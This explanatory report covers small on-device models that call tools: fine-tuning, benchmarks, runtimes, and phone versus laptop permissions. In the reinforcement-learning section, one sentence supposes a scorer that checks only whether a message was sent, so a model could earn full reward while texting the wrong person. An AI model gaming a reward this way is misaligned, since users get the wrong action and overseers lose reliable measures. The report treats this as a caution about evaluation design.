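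Skills also save space. FunctionGemma can in principle handle 32,000 tokens, but Google used a context of 1,024 when measuring it on a phone. A declaration like the one for `find_contact` takes roughly 50 tokens, so about 20 of them would fill that context before the user typed anything.

The disadvantage is that the model has to make one more correct choice. Brick says that Gemma 4's four-billion-parameter version chooses reasonably well among about eight skills. It can also reliably use a different skill for each new message, but it only sometimes succeeds in combining several skills in one answer. His team had been experimenting for only two or three weeks, so later versions may do better. Users can load new skills from a web address, so an installed model's abilities may change long after the download.

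When an app declares more than five tools, a separate part of Needle 2's network compares the request with every schema and puts only the five closest matches in the context. The grammar then covers only those five, so the model cannot call the right tool if it isn't among them.

### Training on examples

*Supervised fine-tuning* continues a model's training on examples of correct behaviour. An example for tool calling contains the tool declarations, a request and the right call, and sometimes also the tool's result and a final answer. The training software adjusts the weights to reduce the *loss*:

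loss = −Σ log p(correct token | all the text before it)

*Extending FunctionGemma for Practical On-Device Mobile Function Calling* (Rezagholizadeh and Samiee, 2026) limits this sum to the tokens the model has to write. Otherwise, much of the training would go into reproducing the tool declarations, which make up most of the text.

Google made FunctionGemma by training its small Gemma 3 model on public tool definitions and on conversations that include tool calls, their results and clarifying questions. According to the model card, which is reproduced in Unsloth's *functiongemma-270m-it*, developers should fine-tune FunctionGemma again for their own task.

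This second round can teach the model rules that aren't in any schema. *A Guide to Fine-Tuning FunctionGemma* (Ji, 2026) describes a company assistant that can search either internal documents or Google. A question about the limit for travel meals should go to the internal documents, but the original model often picked the wrong tool or offered to discuss the policy. After eight passes over the training data, the model followed the company's rule. The example illustrates the method, but Ji gives no accuracy figures.

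Fine-tuning can make a model too dependent on the function names it has seen. *Function masking*, used to train the 2024 Hammer models, replaces the names in training examples with random strings, so the model has to choose functions by their descriptions. Rezagholizadeh and Samiee credit the method with making on-device models more robust. Octopus v2 took the opposite approach, training the model to rely on a special token for each function.

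Fine-tuning needs thousands of examples, and developers usually get them from a larger model. Training a small model on a larger one's output is called *distillation*. For the first version of Needle, which had 26 million parameters, Cactus used Gemini to generate 2 billion tokens of function-calling data for 15 kinds of tools. Training on this data took 45 minutes. Distillation makes specialist models cheap to train, but if the larger model also writes the test requests, they will resemble the training data more than real users' requests do.

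### Training in simulated environments

A model trained only on examples of correct calls gets no practice at recovering from its own mistakes. In *reinforcement learning*, the model attempts whole tasks, a program scores each attempt, and training makes the choices in successful attempts more likely.

*Deploy local agents everywhere with LFM2.5-2.6B* describes how Liquid AI trained a model of 2.6 billion parameters to use tools. The model runs inside an existing agent harness, such as OpenClaw or Hermes Agent, and acts in a sandbox, an isolated environment where mistakes do no damage. Separate software records every token the model writes and uses this record, along with rewards, to update the weights. The harness needs no changes, so the model trains with the same software that people use.

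This kind of training is closer to an agent's real work than training on single calls, but its value depends on the scoring. If the program checked only that the model sent a message, the model could earn the full reward even if it texted the wrong person named Ana.

### FunctionGemma on Mobile Actions

Google uses the Mobile Actions data set to demonstrate fine-tuning. Google's *Fine-tune FunctionGemma 270M for Mobile Actions* lists the data set's seven functions: turning the flashlight on, turning it off, creating a contact, sending an email, showing a place on a map, opening the Wi-Fi settings and creating a calendar event. Every example includes the declarations of all seven functions, the date and time, a request and the expected calls. The test portion has 961 examples.

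Fine-tuning raised FunctionGemma's accuracy on this phone-command test from 58% to 85%. Google also advertises the same result as a 47% improvement, which is the relative gain.

Rezagholizadeh and Samiee ran the test themselves and got 58.8% for the original model and 90.3% for the fine-tuned version that Google had published. The second score is somewhat higher than Google's own figure, and they don't explain the difference. The fine-tuned version named the right functions 99.8% of the time, so nearly all its errors were in the arguments, which three of the seven functions don't take. It did worst on map requests, at 74.3%, because the model has to write the place name in its own words and the test requires an exact match.

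Brick reports a similar gain on ten app functions, from about 46% to over 90% for eight of them and to the 80s for the other two. He doesn't say whether his team kept the test requests separate from the training data, so this is weaker evidence than the Mobile Actions result.

### Extending FunctionGemma to 15 more functions

In September 2026, Rezagholizadeh and Samiee published a test of this approach's limits. They chose 15 functions, most of them missing from Mobile Actions, including phone calls, text messages, screenshots, screen brightness and opening apps. A larger model wrote about 300 requests for each function and about 5,000 that combined several functions. A program then repaired or removed examples with invalid calls.

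This left about 9,500 examples, and the researchers used 965 of them as the test. They trained one model on only the new functions and another on both the new functions and Google's. The table shows how often each model got every function name and every argument exactly right.

| Model | 15 new functions | Google's 7 functions |
|---|---|---|
| Original FunctionGemma | 29.3% | 58.8% |
| Google's fine-tuned version | 17.2% | 90.3% |
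| Fine-tuned on the new functions | 76.5% | 60.2% |
| Fine-tuned on both sets | 76.5% | 82.3% |

Google's fine-tuned version did worse on the new functions than the original model. The researchers suspect that it defaults to calls it has already learned, such as opening the Wi-Fi settings. Training on both sets of functions avoids most of this problem, but lowers the score on Google's functions by 8 points.

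The model trained only on the new functions picked the right function every time and made mistakes only in the arguments. For example, it scored 0% on phone calls because it always left out the setting for whether to dial directly or just open the dial pad. The researchers therefore also tried a looser scoring rule that forgives missing optional arguments, and the model scored 100%. That rule is too generous because the text of an SMS is optional in their schema, so an empty message to Ana could count as a success. They expect that filling in default values would raise the strict score to about 84%, which is a more believable estimate of how often the phone would do what the user wanted.

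The score would probably be even lower on real requests, because the test requests came from the same larger model as the training data, were all in English, and never needed a follow-up question.

The researchers also built a demonstration app for a Pixel 8 Pro, where a request took about 13 seconds, including 9 before the tool ran. The model itself can be much faster. On the older Pixel 7 Pro, Zheng and colleagues measured FunctionGemma reading 1,916 tokens a second and writing 142. At those speeds, reading 1,000 tokens and writing a 50-token call would take about 0.9 seconds, so most of the delay probably comes from the app.

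### Needle 2

Needle 2, released in 2026, has one-sixth as many parameters as FunctionGemma. The model and the software that runs it come as a single 14 MB file, and a session uses 28 MB of memory. On a Raspberry Pi 5, it generates about 500 tokens a second, compared with 7.6 for Gemma 4 E2B. Pebble, a maker of wearable devices, uses it in the app for a screenless ring.

Cactus reasons that a tool caller needs very little knowledge of the world, because the request and the tool descriptions already contain almost everything that belongs in the call. Most language models store much of their knowledge in *feed-forward layers*, which also contain most of their parameters. *A Controlled Study of Attention-Only Transformers* (2026), the research behind Needle 2's design, found that removing these layers from a 20-layer model eliminates 72% of its parameters. Needle 2 replaces them with a fixed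 mathematical operation that has almost no weights.

Cactus also trained Needle 2 at about 2 bits per weight from the start. Prejzner found that ordinary models tend to collapse when compressed that far after training, but Cactus reports no loss of quality on its tests.

Needle 2 scored 63.7% on Mobile Actions in Cactus' own test, about the same as the original FunctionGemma's 64.0%. This comparison favours Needle 2 because Google meant developers to fine-tune FunctionGemma before using it, and the fine-tuned version scores 85% to 90%.

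Needle 2 does much worse when a request needs several calls. The table gives Cactus' results on three sets of tests. DroidCall uses Android functions, and Seal-Tools gives the model long lists of tools to choose from. An answer counts as correct only if the functions, their order and all the argument values are right.

| Test | One call | Two or three calls | Four or more calls |
|---|---|---|---|
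| Mobile Actions | 71.3% | 48.4% | – |
| DroidCall | 22.1% | 0% | – |
| Seal-Tools, familiar kinds of tools | 63.0% | 21.8% | 14.6% |
| Seal-Tools, new kinds of tools | 56.4% | 27.1% | 15.4% |

Needle 2's 0% on DroidCall comes from only 24 requests, but FunctionGemma also failed all of them. On the Seal-Tools requests with four or more calls, FunctionGemma scored 2.1%, even lower than Needle 2's 6.3%.

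Developers can fine-tune Needle too, with mixed results. *Needle — KAIYA Tool-Calling Model (R3)* reports that the first version of Needle reached 94% exact matches on 45 tools after an hour and a half of training on a graphics card with 6 GB of memory. THOX fine-tuned Needle 2 to control THOX devices, but saw no improvement and kept the original. In turnercore's experiment, the developer's existing model scored 96.1%, far above the fine-tuned Needle 2.

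By October 2026, Cactus was advertising Needle 3, the successor to Needle 2, in sizes from 8 to 29 MB. *Whistle* (Mroz and Ndubuaku, 2026) introduces a 16.9 MB speech recognition model that runs alongside Needle, so a device can turn a voice recording into tool calls offline.

### Specialists and general agency

Mobile Actions mainly tests whether a model can translate a sentence into a command. A model that does this reliably for seven or fifteen phone commands is useful, but an agent also has to use one result to choose the next step, notice when a tool fails, and work with tools that weren't in its training data. The specialists do poorly on the parts of this that researchers have tested. Google's fine-tuned FunctionGemma got worse at unfamiliar functions, and Needle 2's accuracy falls sharply as the number of calls grows. Needle 2 can also attend directly only to its instructions, its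 tool declarations, and the last 256 tokens, which is very little for a long task.

Both companies expect other models to handle harder requests. Google suggests that FunctionGemma handle common commands on the phone and pass complex ones to a larger model, such as Gemma 3 27B. Needle 2 gives each answer a confidence score, so an app can pass the request to a larger model when the score is low. Fine-tuned versions of Needle 2 don't report a score, so they lack this safeguard.

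The high scores are therefore weak evidence that a tiny model can act as a general agent. They also give little reason to think that larger phone-class models can't, since Gemma 4 E2B has many times more parameters and can use new tools from their descriptions alone.

A specialist model can still be part of an agent if the harness does the planning or one of the model's tools starts a more capable system. The 45 tools in the KAIYA version of Needle include `payments`, `cronjob`, `delegation` and `agent_loop`.

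## Which models, frameworks and apps bring tool calling to phones and laptops?

Several groups usually work on a tool-calling model before it reaches a phone or laptop. For example, Alibaba's Qwen team publishes the weights of Qwen3.5 9B on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models. At 16 bits each, the weights take up about 18 GB, which is more memory than most laptops have free, so other people compress them and upload the result. One compressed copy, ConfamNode's *Qwen3.5-9B-quantized.w4a16*, stores the weights at 4 bits each and keeps the numbers the model computes as it runs at 16 bits.

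The *runtime* is the software that loads the weights and does the calculations. Runtimes often need their own file formats, so the same model is distributed in several formats, such as GGUF for llama.cpp, MLX for Macs and ONNX for Microsoft's software. An app then adds a chat window and, if its developer wants the model to take actions, a harness with tools.

After the first upload, others can share and run the model without Alibaba's help. Hugging Face offers a one-line command for downloading and running ConfamNode's copy, as it does for Alibaba's own models.

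Tool calling can fail at any of these points. Qwen's model card for the 4-billion-parameter version gives separate commands for starting a server with and without tool support. The first names a parser, which finds the tool calls in the model's text. As with FunctionGemma, the wrong parser or a damaged chat template can look like a model failure.

### The models

The table covers the main model families that people run on their own devices. Sizes are the number of parameters times 4 bits, so real files are often somewhat larger. A dash marks an unconfirmed detail.

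| Model | Parameters | Weights at 4 bits | Licence | Released | Tool support |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 E2B | 5.1 billion (2.3 effective) | 2.6 GB, phone | Apache 2.0 | April 2026 | Built in |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 8 billion (4.5 effective) | 4 GB, phone | Apache 2.0 | April 2026 | Built in |
| Gemma 4 12B | 12 billion | 6 GB, laptop | Apache 2.0 | June 2026 | Built in |
| Qwen3.5 0.8B | 0.8 billion | 0.4 GB, phone | Apache 2.0 | March 2026 | Built in |
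| Qwen3.5 2B | 2 billion | 1 GB, phone | Apache 2.0 | March 2026 | Built in |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 4 billion | 2 GB, phone | Apache 2.0 | March 2026 | Built in |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 9 billion | 4.5 GB, laptop | Apache 2.0 | March 2026 | Built in |
| Qwen3.6 27B | 27 billion | 14 GB, laptop | Apache 2.0 | April 2026 | Built in |
| Qwen4-35B-A3B | 35 billion (about 3 active) | at least 17.5 GB, laptop | Apache 2.0 | December 2026 | Built in, with adjustable reasoning |
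| Phi-4-mini | 3.8 billion | 1.9 GB, phone | MIT | February 2025 | Functions listed in the system prompt |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 1.2 billion | 0.6 GB, phone | Llama 3.2 Community License | September 2024 | Functions listed in the prompt |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 3.2 billion | 1.6 GB, phone | Llama 3.2 Community License | September 2024 | Functions listed in the prompt |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 30 billion | 15 GB, laptop | – | – | – |

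The MIT licence is about as permissive as Apache 2.0. Meta's Llama licence is stricter. It lists forbidden uses and requires companies with more than 700 million monthly users to get Meta's permission. Meta can sue over violations, but the licence places no technical limits on a copy someone has already downloaded.

Phone-class models tend to have about 4 billion parameters. When Liu Qingfeng, chairman of the Chinese AI company iFlytek, presented a model of that size, he argued that it is both the smallest size that can do agent tasks and the largest that runs on mainstream consumer hardware, according to *端云协同，打通AI落地关键堵点* (2026) in the Chinese science newspaper 科技日报. TechEBlog's *Alibaba Qwen 3.5 On-Device AI iPhone 17* recommends the smaller 0.8B and 2B versions of Qwen3.5 for devices where memory and battery life are critical.

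The weights of Qwen3.5 4B fit easily on a phone, but they don't leave enough memory for a long conversation. Qwen advises keeping room for at least 128,000 tokens because the model generates long reasoning before it answers. Only 8 of its 32 layers keep a key-value cache that grows with the text. Each of these layers stores 2 × 4 × 256 numbers per token, so at 16 bits per number the cache grows by about 33 KB per token. At 128,000 tokens it takes up over 4 GB, twice the size of the compressed weights. Together, the cache and weights would fill the roughly 6 GB available on an iPhone with 12 GB of memory. A phone app therefore has to compress the cache or use a much shorter context than Qwen recommends.

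Laptop users have more choice. *Introducing Gemma 4 12B* (Lacombe and Martins, 2026) presents Google's 12-billion-parameter model as one for laptops. The model is "encoder-free", meaning it handles images and other media without the separate network most models use to convert them. It takes up about 6 GB, which leaves room for other programs on a laptop with 16 GB of memory.

Qwen4-35B-A3B is the newest model in the table. TechNode's *Alibaba opens Qwen4-35B-A3B with multimodal input and million-token context* (2026) reported its release on December 4, 2026. It accepts text, images and video, and Alibaba trained it for coding and for long stretches of office-style work. Users can choose among four levels of reasoning effort or turn reasoning off. It already runs in llama.cpp, Ollama and MLX.

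The main part of the model has 35 billion parameters, which take up 17.5 GB at 4 bits. With some additional embeddings, the model needs a laptop with at least 24 GB of memory, and 32 GB is more comfortable. Because it is a mixture-of-experts model, it uses only about 3 billion parameters per token, or 1.5 GB. A laptop that can read 150 GB a second from memory could therefore generate up to about 100 tokens a second. The model also combines two kinds of attention that use less memory on long texts, although few laptops could hold anything close to its advertised context of over a million tokens.

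### Phi and Llama

Microsoft and Meta helped make small models popular, but both have released much less for phones recently than Google and Alibaba.

The current general-purpose Phi model for phones appears to be Phi-4-mini, from February 2025. Microsoft has since released other small Phi models, but they are trained mainly for mathematical reasoning and are less useful for calling tools. Phi-4-mini is more than a year older than Gemma 4.

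Meta's small Llama line has stalled. Llama 3.2 came out in September 2024, and the smallest version of its successor, Llama 4, has 109 billion parameters, too many for a phone. *多模态大模型边缘部署与推理加速技术综述* (陈 and 舒, 2026), a Chinese survey from April 2026 of models for phones and similar hardware, still lists the 1- and 3-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.2 as the newest small Llamas. The survey is incomplete, though; its list of Phi models ends at Phi-3 and omits Phi-4-mini. Meta later released Muse Glimmer 30B under a new name, but at 15 GB it is too large to replace Llama 3.2 on a phone.

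Although Meta has moved on from Llama 3.2, the model still runs in all the popular local apps, and developers who fine-tuned it in 2024 can keep using their versions.

### Google's two routes on Android

Google offers app developers two ways to run a model on an Android phone. The first is LiteRT-LM, an open-source runtime that grew out of Google's older TensorFlow Lite. The developer picks an open-weight model such as Gemma 4 E2B, and the app downloads it and runs it on the phone's main processor, graphics processor or NPU, as AI Edge Gallery does. The runtime also works on iPhones and laptops. Because Android keeps each app's files separate, two apps that both use E2B normally store two copies, about 5 GB in total.

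AICore, the second route, is a part of Android that keeps one copy of a model for all apps. Apps reach the model through an interface such as Google's ML Kit Prompt API, and Google downloads and updates it. AICore has no direct access to the internet and can't open the user's calendar or photos. The model can use only what the app puts in the prompt and the functions the app offers.

The model in AICore is Gemini Nano. Its newest version, Nano 4, is based on Gemma 4. Google optimized Nano 4 for speed and quality on Android devices, and says it is up to four times faster than the previous version and uses up to 60% less battery.

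The relationship between Gemma 4 and Nano 4 was clear in the developer preview, which opened before any phone came with Nano 4. Developers could download Gemma 4 E2B and E4B into AICore, where E2B was three times as fast. Google labelled the fast option "Gemini Nano 4 Fast" in the preview's menu and promised that code written for Gemma 4 would work on Nano 4 phones without changes. On phones without a supported chip, the preview ran on the main processor, and Google said its speed there was not representative.

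So Nano 4 is a tuned, closed version of an open model. Google describes the changes only as optimizations, so it is less clear how much extra training the model received. A score for E2B is good evidence of roughly what Nano 4 Fast can do, but it doesn't measure Nano 4 Fast directly.

An interface can also restrict what a model can do. Gemma 4 supported tool calling from its release and used it in AI Edge Gallery. In the AICore preview, the same models at first had no tool calling, system prompts or reasoning mode, though Google said it would add these during the preview. The interface that O'Reilly used for the bike-sharing agent in November came later.

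### Apple, Microsoft and Meta

Apple also offers both open and closed software for running models. The open option, MLX, is a free library for running and training models on Apple's chips. The main processor and graphics processor on these chips share memory, so a MacBook with 32 GB can give most of it to a model. Many Windows laptops have a separate graphics card with only 6 or 8 GB. People usually convert open-weight models to MLX's format within days of a release. MLX only does the calculations, so the program built on it controls what the model can access.

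Apple's Foundation Models framework is the closed option. A developer writes each tool as code inside the app, and the framework runs that code when the model calls the tool. The model can therefore read the user's contacts only if the app already has permission to do so.

Apple's current line has two on-device models and three cloud models, according to 科技日报. The newspaper says the on-device models quickly handle the user's personal context, and the cloud models handle agents' tool calls and complex reasoning. This division of work probably describes Apple's own assistant, since other companies' apps have been able to call tools with the on-device model since 2025.

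Microsoft's Foundry Local downloads open-weight models, including Microsoft's own Phi and Qwen, and runs them on a Windows PC or a Mac. Other programs on the same computer can send it requests in the format that OpenAI uses for its hosted models, so a developer can switch an existing agent to a local model by changing the address it sends requests to. Foundry Local picks a version of the model that suits the computer's processor, graphics card or NPU.

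Phi Silica is a closed model related to Microsoft's open Phi models. Microsoft adapted it for the NPUs in Copilot+ PCs, its category of Windows laptops with fast AI hardware. It comes with Windows, and apps use it through a Windows API. Microsoft introduced it for tasks such as summarizing and rewriting text, in which the model works only with the text it receives.

Meta offers no built-in phone model of this kind. Its open-source runtime, ExecuTorch, turns models written in PyTorch, the most common software for AI research, into compact files for phones, headsets and smart glasses. Meta uses it in its own apps and worked with chip makers to run compressed versions of Llama 3.2 on it. ExecuTorch returns only tokens, so the app has to find the tool calls in the output, check them and execute them.

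### Local apps

Most people who run open-weight models on purpose install an app rather than use these frameworks directly, and many of the apps depend on the same software.

*llama.cpp* is an open-source program that Georgi Gerganov started in 2023 to run Meta's first Llama model on a MacBook. It now runs nearly every popular open-weight model family on almost any processor. Its GGUF format stores the weights, the vocabulary and the chat template in a single file. It includes a small server that can return tool calls to other programs.

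*Ollama* downloads and starts a model with one command, then runs in the background and answers requests from other programs on the computer. It doesn't read the user's files by itself, so its permissions matter less than those of the program that connects to it, which may be a chat window or a coding agent with full access to a project.

*LM Studio* does much the same with a graphical interface and can use either llama.cpp or MLX. It can connect to MCP servers, so a user can give a model access to files, a browser or a database by adding a few lines to a settings file. It asks for approval before running a tool, but users can switch this off for tools they trust.

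PocketPal runs llama.cpp on iPhones and Android phones. Users can search Hugging Face in the app, download a model as a GGUF file and chat with it offline. PocketPal began as a chat app, and a plain chat window doesn't provide any tools for the model to call.

*AI Edge Gallery* has many more features, including the skills, calendar functions and MCP connections described earlier. Google also recommends it as a way for developers to try Gemma 4 if their phones don't support AICore.

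### Permissions on phones and laptops

Android and iOS put every app in a *sandbox*. The app has its own storage, can't read other apps' files, and must ask the user before it reads contacts, the calendar or the location. These limits still apply when the app carries out a model's tool calls, however capable the model is.

A laptop program normally runs with all the rights of the user who started it. If the harness gives the model a *shell*, a tool for typing commands to the operating system, the model can do nearly anything the user could do from a keyboard. The table compares the two cases.

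| Action | Ordinary phone app | Laptop agent with a shell |
|---|---|---|
| Read another app's files | Not possible, unless the user or the other app shares them | Possible for most files the user can open; macOS asks before the first access to some folders |
| Text Ana | On an iPhone, the app can fill in the message, but the user has to tap "send"; on Android, the app needs a permission that Google Play gives to few apps | Possible through any messaging program or service that accepts commands |
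| Delete the user's documents | Only in folders the user has opened to the app | One command |
| Install and run a new program | The system blocks this or asks the user | Often possible without an administrator's password |
| Operate other apps' buttons | Not possible on an iPhone; on Android, the user has to turn on a special accessibility setting | Possible with extra software, and on a Mac with the user's approval |
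| Work for an hour | The system may pause or close the app | Possible until the laptop sleeps or the battery runs out |

The example agent on Qwen's model card gives a model access to a laptop with little setup. The code starts an MCP file server with access to one folder, the user's Desktop. It then sends the model two requests, one to help organize the desktop and one to build a website about dogs and save it there. The file server should refuse requests for other folders, but if the user also gives the model a shell, the model can use it to open files in those folders anyway.

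By default, the example sends its requests to a model on Alibaba's servers. The settings for a local model are included but switched off, so the user has to swap a few lines to use one. The permissions stay the same after the swap, so a wrong tool call can do just as much damage.

Coding agents get even more freedom to act because their tasks require it. In Android Studio, Google's program for writing Android apps, a developer can choose Gemma 4 as the local model for Agent Mode. Google says it can then reorganize old code, build a whole app, or keep applying fixes until the code works. On a phone, an app sends a prompt to a model from the same family and gets an answer back. For coding on a laptop, Qwen recommends Qwen Code, an open-source agent that runs in the terminal.

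Users can limit a laptop agent's access by running it in a *container*, a closed-off environment with only the files it needs, or under a separate account. They have to set this up themselves, whereas phones sandbox every app by default.

The phone's sandbox confines the app but not the servers that the app contacts. If a user connects AI Edge Gallery to an MCP server on a home computer, and that server offers a shell, a model on the phone can delete files on the computer. The phone's operating system would detect only network traffic.

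Phone makers see the sandbox as a serious obstacle to useful agents. 松果财经's *荣耀与阿里加深合作，AI手机是谁的必争之地？* (2026), an article on AI phones by a Chinese business outlet, points out that a model may interpret a request correctly and still get stuck on permissions, missing interfaces or an unexpected page, leaving the user to tap through the apps. In South Korea, 김 (2026), in *[테크 차이나] AI 스마트폰 경쟁, 이제는 '모델' 아닌 '권한' 싸움…승부처는 에이전트*, reports that people in the industry expect system permissions, services and users' trust to decide the competition more than model quality does.

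A company that makes a phone's operating system can give its own agent more rights. Android already does a version of this with AppFunctions, which requires an agent to have a special permission to call other apps' functions. Alibaba and the phone maker HONOR have gone much further.

### Qwen Intelligence

Alibaba launched Qwen Intelligence, a package for phone makers that users can't download, on September 22, 2026. It includes everything from models adapted to phones to finished agents, according to *Alibaba Launches Qwen Intelligence to Power Next-Generation Agentic Smartphones* (Zhang, 2026) on Alibaba's news site. HONOR is the first customer, for its Magic9 series, released on September 28, and its Robot Phone.

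The package has three agents, according to *不造手机，阿里凭什么做AI手机“Agent底座”？* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology site 智东西. The Mobile Planner Agent divides a request into steps. If the user asks for a business trip to Shanghai on Monday, it plans the flight, hotel and calendar entries, and suggests alternatives if the airline cancels the flight. The Mobile-Use Agent carries out actions in apps. The Mobile Creative Agent makes and edits images.

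The Mobile-Use Agent first looks for a programmatic interface, such as an MCP server or a link that opens the right page of an app. If there isn't one, it reads the screen and taps the buttons itself, so it can use apps whose developers did nothing to support it. An ordinary iPhone or Android app needs special access to control other apps this way.

HONOR reports that its assistant, YOYO, can carry out more than 100 steps in one task, up from 14 a year earlier. It averages 3.6 seconds per on-screen operation, so 100 operations would take about six minutes. According to 钛媒体's *十年蜕变之作，荣耀Magic9系列写下越级答案*, a promotional article about the Magic9, the operating system now gives permissions to the agent instead of the app. This change removes much of the protection in the table above, so the agent's own rules have to replace it.

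Alibaba has three such rules. The agent refuses illegal or high-risk requests. It hands control back to the user for important decisions, such as spending money or deleting data, and for actions that a platform requires people to take themselves, such as posting a comment. Unlike a sandbox, these rules work only if the software correctly classifies each action before taking it.

### What runs on the phone

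Alibaba markets Qwen Intelligence as a combination of device and cloud, which makes it hard to tell how much of it is local.

According to *荣耀产品线总裁方飞：与阿里共建五大垂域模型与解决方案* (2026), a report by the Chinese financial site 财经网 on a speech by HONOR's product chief, Fang Fei, HONOR built the harness into the phone's operating system, MagicOS 11, which is its version of Android. The harness connects the models with perception, planning, tool calls and execution. HONOR also says the assistant's memory of the user builds up on the device and that sensitive data doesn't stay in the cloud. That wording would still allow the phone to send such data to a server briefly.

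Details of the models are less clear, but HONOR and Alibaba are developing five together. Yicai Global's *Alibaba Launches New Qwen AI Phone Solution With Honor as First Adopter* lists five abilities that they are adapting: perception on the device, visual understanding, quick responses, complex reasoning and operating the screen. In *荣耀Agentic OS全栈技术揭秘*, a report from a July conference, 钟 (2026) writes that the companies first set limits on power use, memory and response time, then chose each model's size to fit. A "Pro" model handles complex reasoning and a "Fast" one operates the screen.

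Choosing model sizes to fit a phone's memory makes sense only if at least some of the models run on the phone. Consistent with this, 智东西 reported that China's internet regulator added HONOR's YOYO Claw to its register of on-device generative AI services for phones on September 23. But 科技日报 presents the partnership as an example of splitting work between device and cloud, with different tasks going to different models. Neither company has said where each of the five models runs.

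Most likely, perception and screen control run on the phone, since delays and uploaded screenshots would be most troublesome for those tasks, and at least some of the heavy planning runs on servers. HONOR is trying to move more onto the device. 钟 describes a technique that keeps half of a model's parameters in the phone's storage and loads them when needed, similar to what Google does with Gemma 4's lookup tables. HONOR's own agent model from March 2026 has 13 billion parameters. At 4 bits per parameter, it would take up 6.5 GB, but only about 3.3 GB of memory if half stayed in storage. HONOR hasn't said that the model runs on its phones in this form.

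HONOR and the chip maker Qualcomm also plan to let the operating system manage models centrally, so that a model stays loaded even if the app using it closes. This would remove one of the main reasons to run long tasks on a server. Their design isolates the model from other software and records its actions for later review.

Although Qwen Intelligence shares a name with Qwen3.5, for the user it is much closer to Gemini Nano than to a downloaded copy of Qwen3.5, because HONOR controls the models, the harness and the permissions, and can change all of them in an update.

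## How well do small models do on tests of tool use and agency?

Small models do well on tests whose tasks take a few tool calls, but much worse on tests of long or open-ended work. Alibaba's Qwen3.5 4B, which fits on a phone, scores 79.9 out of 100 on a common test of customer service but 17.6 on a test of planning.

### BFCL-V4 and τ²-bench

BFCL-V4 is the fourth version of the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard. In its simplest tasks, the model gets one request and has to write the right function call. For example, it might get a function that calculates the area of a triangle and a request for the area of one with a base of 10 and a height of 5. It passes if it names the function and puts 10 and 5 in the right parameters. Some other tasks need several calls at once, while others offer no suitable function, so the model should make no call.

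Version 4 also includes web searches, tasks in which the model has to store facts and find them again later, and conversations of several turns. In some conversations, a function is missing or the user leaves out a necessary value, and the model has to notice. Web search and memory together count for 40% of the total score, conversations for 30%, and three groups of simpler tasks for 10% each.

In τ²-bench, the model works in customer service for an airline, a shop or a phone company, and another language model plays the customer. The model under test has a written policy and tools for reading and changing the company's database. In a typical airline task, a customer asks to move a flight booked with the cheapest kind of ticket, which the policy forbids. The model has to look up the booking, notice the ticket type and refuse, even if the customer insists. The test then compares the database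 with the state it should be in, so the model fails the task if it makes an unauthorized change, however well the conversation went.

The table gives scores by model size. Google DeepMind reports the Gemma scores, and Qwen reports the scores for its 4B and 9B models. The scores for the two smallest Qwen models come from a copy of Qwen's model card posted by the Hugging Face user noizu. The score for the largest Qwen model comes from the *Qwen3.5-35B-A3B* entry in Codesota, a benchmark database.

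| Model | Weights at 4 bits | τ²-bench | BFCL-V4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 0.8B | 0.4 GB, phone | 11.6 | 25.3 |
| Qwen3.5 2B | 1 GB, phone | 48.8 | 43.6 |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 2 GB, phone | 79.9 | 50.3 |
| Gemma 4 E2B | 2.6 GB, phone | 24.5 | – |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 4 GB, phone | 42.2 | – |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 4.5 GB, laptop | 79.1 | 66.1 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 6 GB, laptop | 69.0 | – |
| Gemma 4 26B A4B | 12.6 GB, laptop | 68.2 | – |
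| Gemma 4 31B | 15.4 GB, laptop | 76.9 | – |
| Qwen3.5 35B-A3B | 17.5 GB, laptop | 81.2 | – |

Size makes a large difference among the smallest models. Qwen3.5's τ²-bench score rises from 11.6 at 0.8 billion parameters to 79.9 at 4 billion, then hardly changes up to 35 billion. On BFCL-V4, the 9B model scores almost 16 points higher than the 4B model, so the extra parameters help with some kinds of tool use.

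There is little point in looking for a current frontier score on τ²-bench. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models independently, now uses neither τ²-bench nor BFCL to rank the strongest models. Its methods document, *Intelligence Benchmarking*, lists the telecom part of τ²-bench as a legacy evaluation.

### Comparing Gemma with Qwen

On τ²-bench, Qwen3.5 4B seems almost twice as good as Gemma 4 E4B, but the two developers ran the test differently.

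Qwen changed the airline tasks using fixes that Anthropic proposed in the system card for Claude Opus 4.5. Google mentions no such change. Google describes its score as an "average over 3", presumably the three companies, while Qwen gives a single total without explaining how it combined the results. The method affects the total because the airline has far fewer tasks than the other two companies, so it counts for more in an average of the three companies' scores than in an average of all tasks.

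Qwen's small models and Gemma 4 also reason at very different lengths. Qwen ran its models in thinking mode, with reasoning switched on. Google probably did the same with Gemma 4, since it labels only the older Gemma 3 as "no think".

The airline fixes can't account for the whole gap. Qwen3.5 4B leads Gemma 4 E4B by almost 38 points, and if the airline tasks make up a third of the average, even a change from 0 to 100 on them would move the total by only 33.

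Artificial Analysis ran both families on the same tests, which makes the comparison fairer. Its *Qwen3.5 small models* (2026) gives Qwen3.5 4B a score of 27 and the 2B version 16 on the Intelligence Index, which combines knowledge, reasoning, coding and agent tasks. McCullough reports 19 for Gemma 4 E4B and 15 for E2B. Qwen's 4B model is clearly ahead of E4B, but its 2B model is about level with E2B, despite scoring twice as high on τ²-bench. Qwen's advantage is probably greatest in agent tasks. Among larger models, McCullough reports 44 for Qwen3.5 35B-A3B and 32 for Gemma 4 26B A4B on the agentic part of the index. He considers E2B suitable for "basic function calling".

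Gemma 4 models did better than Qwen3.5 4B on a test of factual questions that subtracts wrong answers from right ones. Gemma 4 E4B scored −20 and E2B scored −24, compared with −57 for Qwen. When Qwen didn't give the right answer, it gave a wrong one 80% of the time instead of declining to answer. This matters for agents because one that does the same might make up Ana's phone number when it should ask for it.

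### Published scores and copies on phones

Developers run these tests on servers, with uncompressed weights and plenty of time. A copy on a phone usually has none of these advantages.

Time is the most obvious problem. Qwen recommends allowing 32,768 tokens of output for most queries. A fast phone chip runs Gemma 4 E2B at about 30 tokens a second. At that speed, a model that used the whole allowance would take 18 minutes to answer. Most answers are shorter, but the small Qwen models do write a lot. Artificial Analysis counted about 390 million output tokens when it ran its index on Qwen3.5 2B, ten times as many as Gemma 4 31B needed.

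A phone app will therefore often switch reasoning off. It is off by default in Qwen3.5 0.8B, which is more likely than the larger versions to get stuck reasoning endlessly. But Qwen reports BFCL-V4 and τ²-bench scores for its smallest models only with reasoning on, a slower setting than most phone users will choose.

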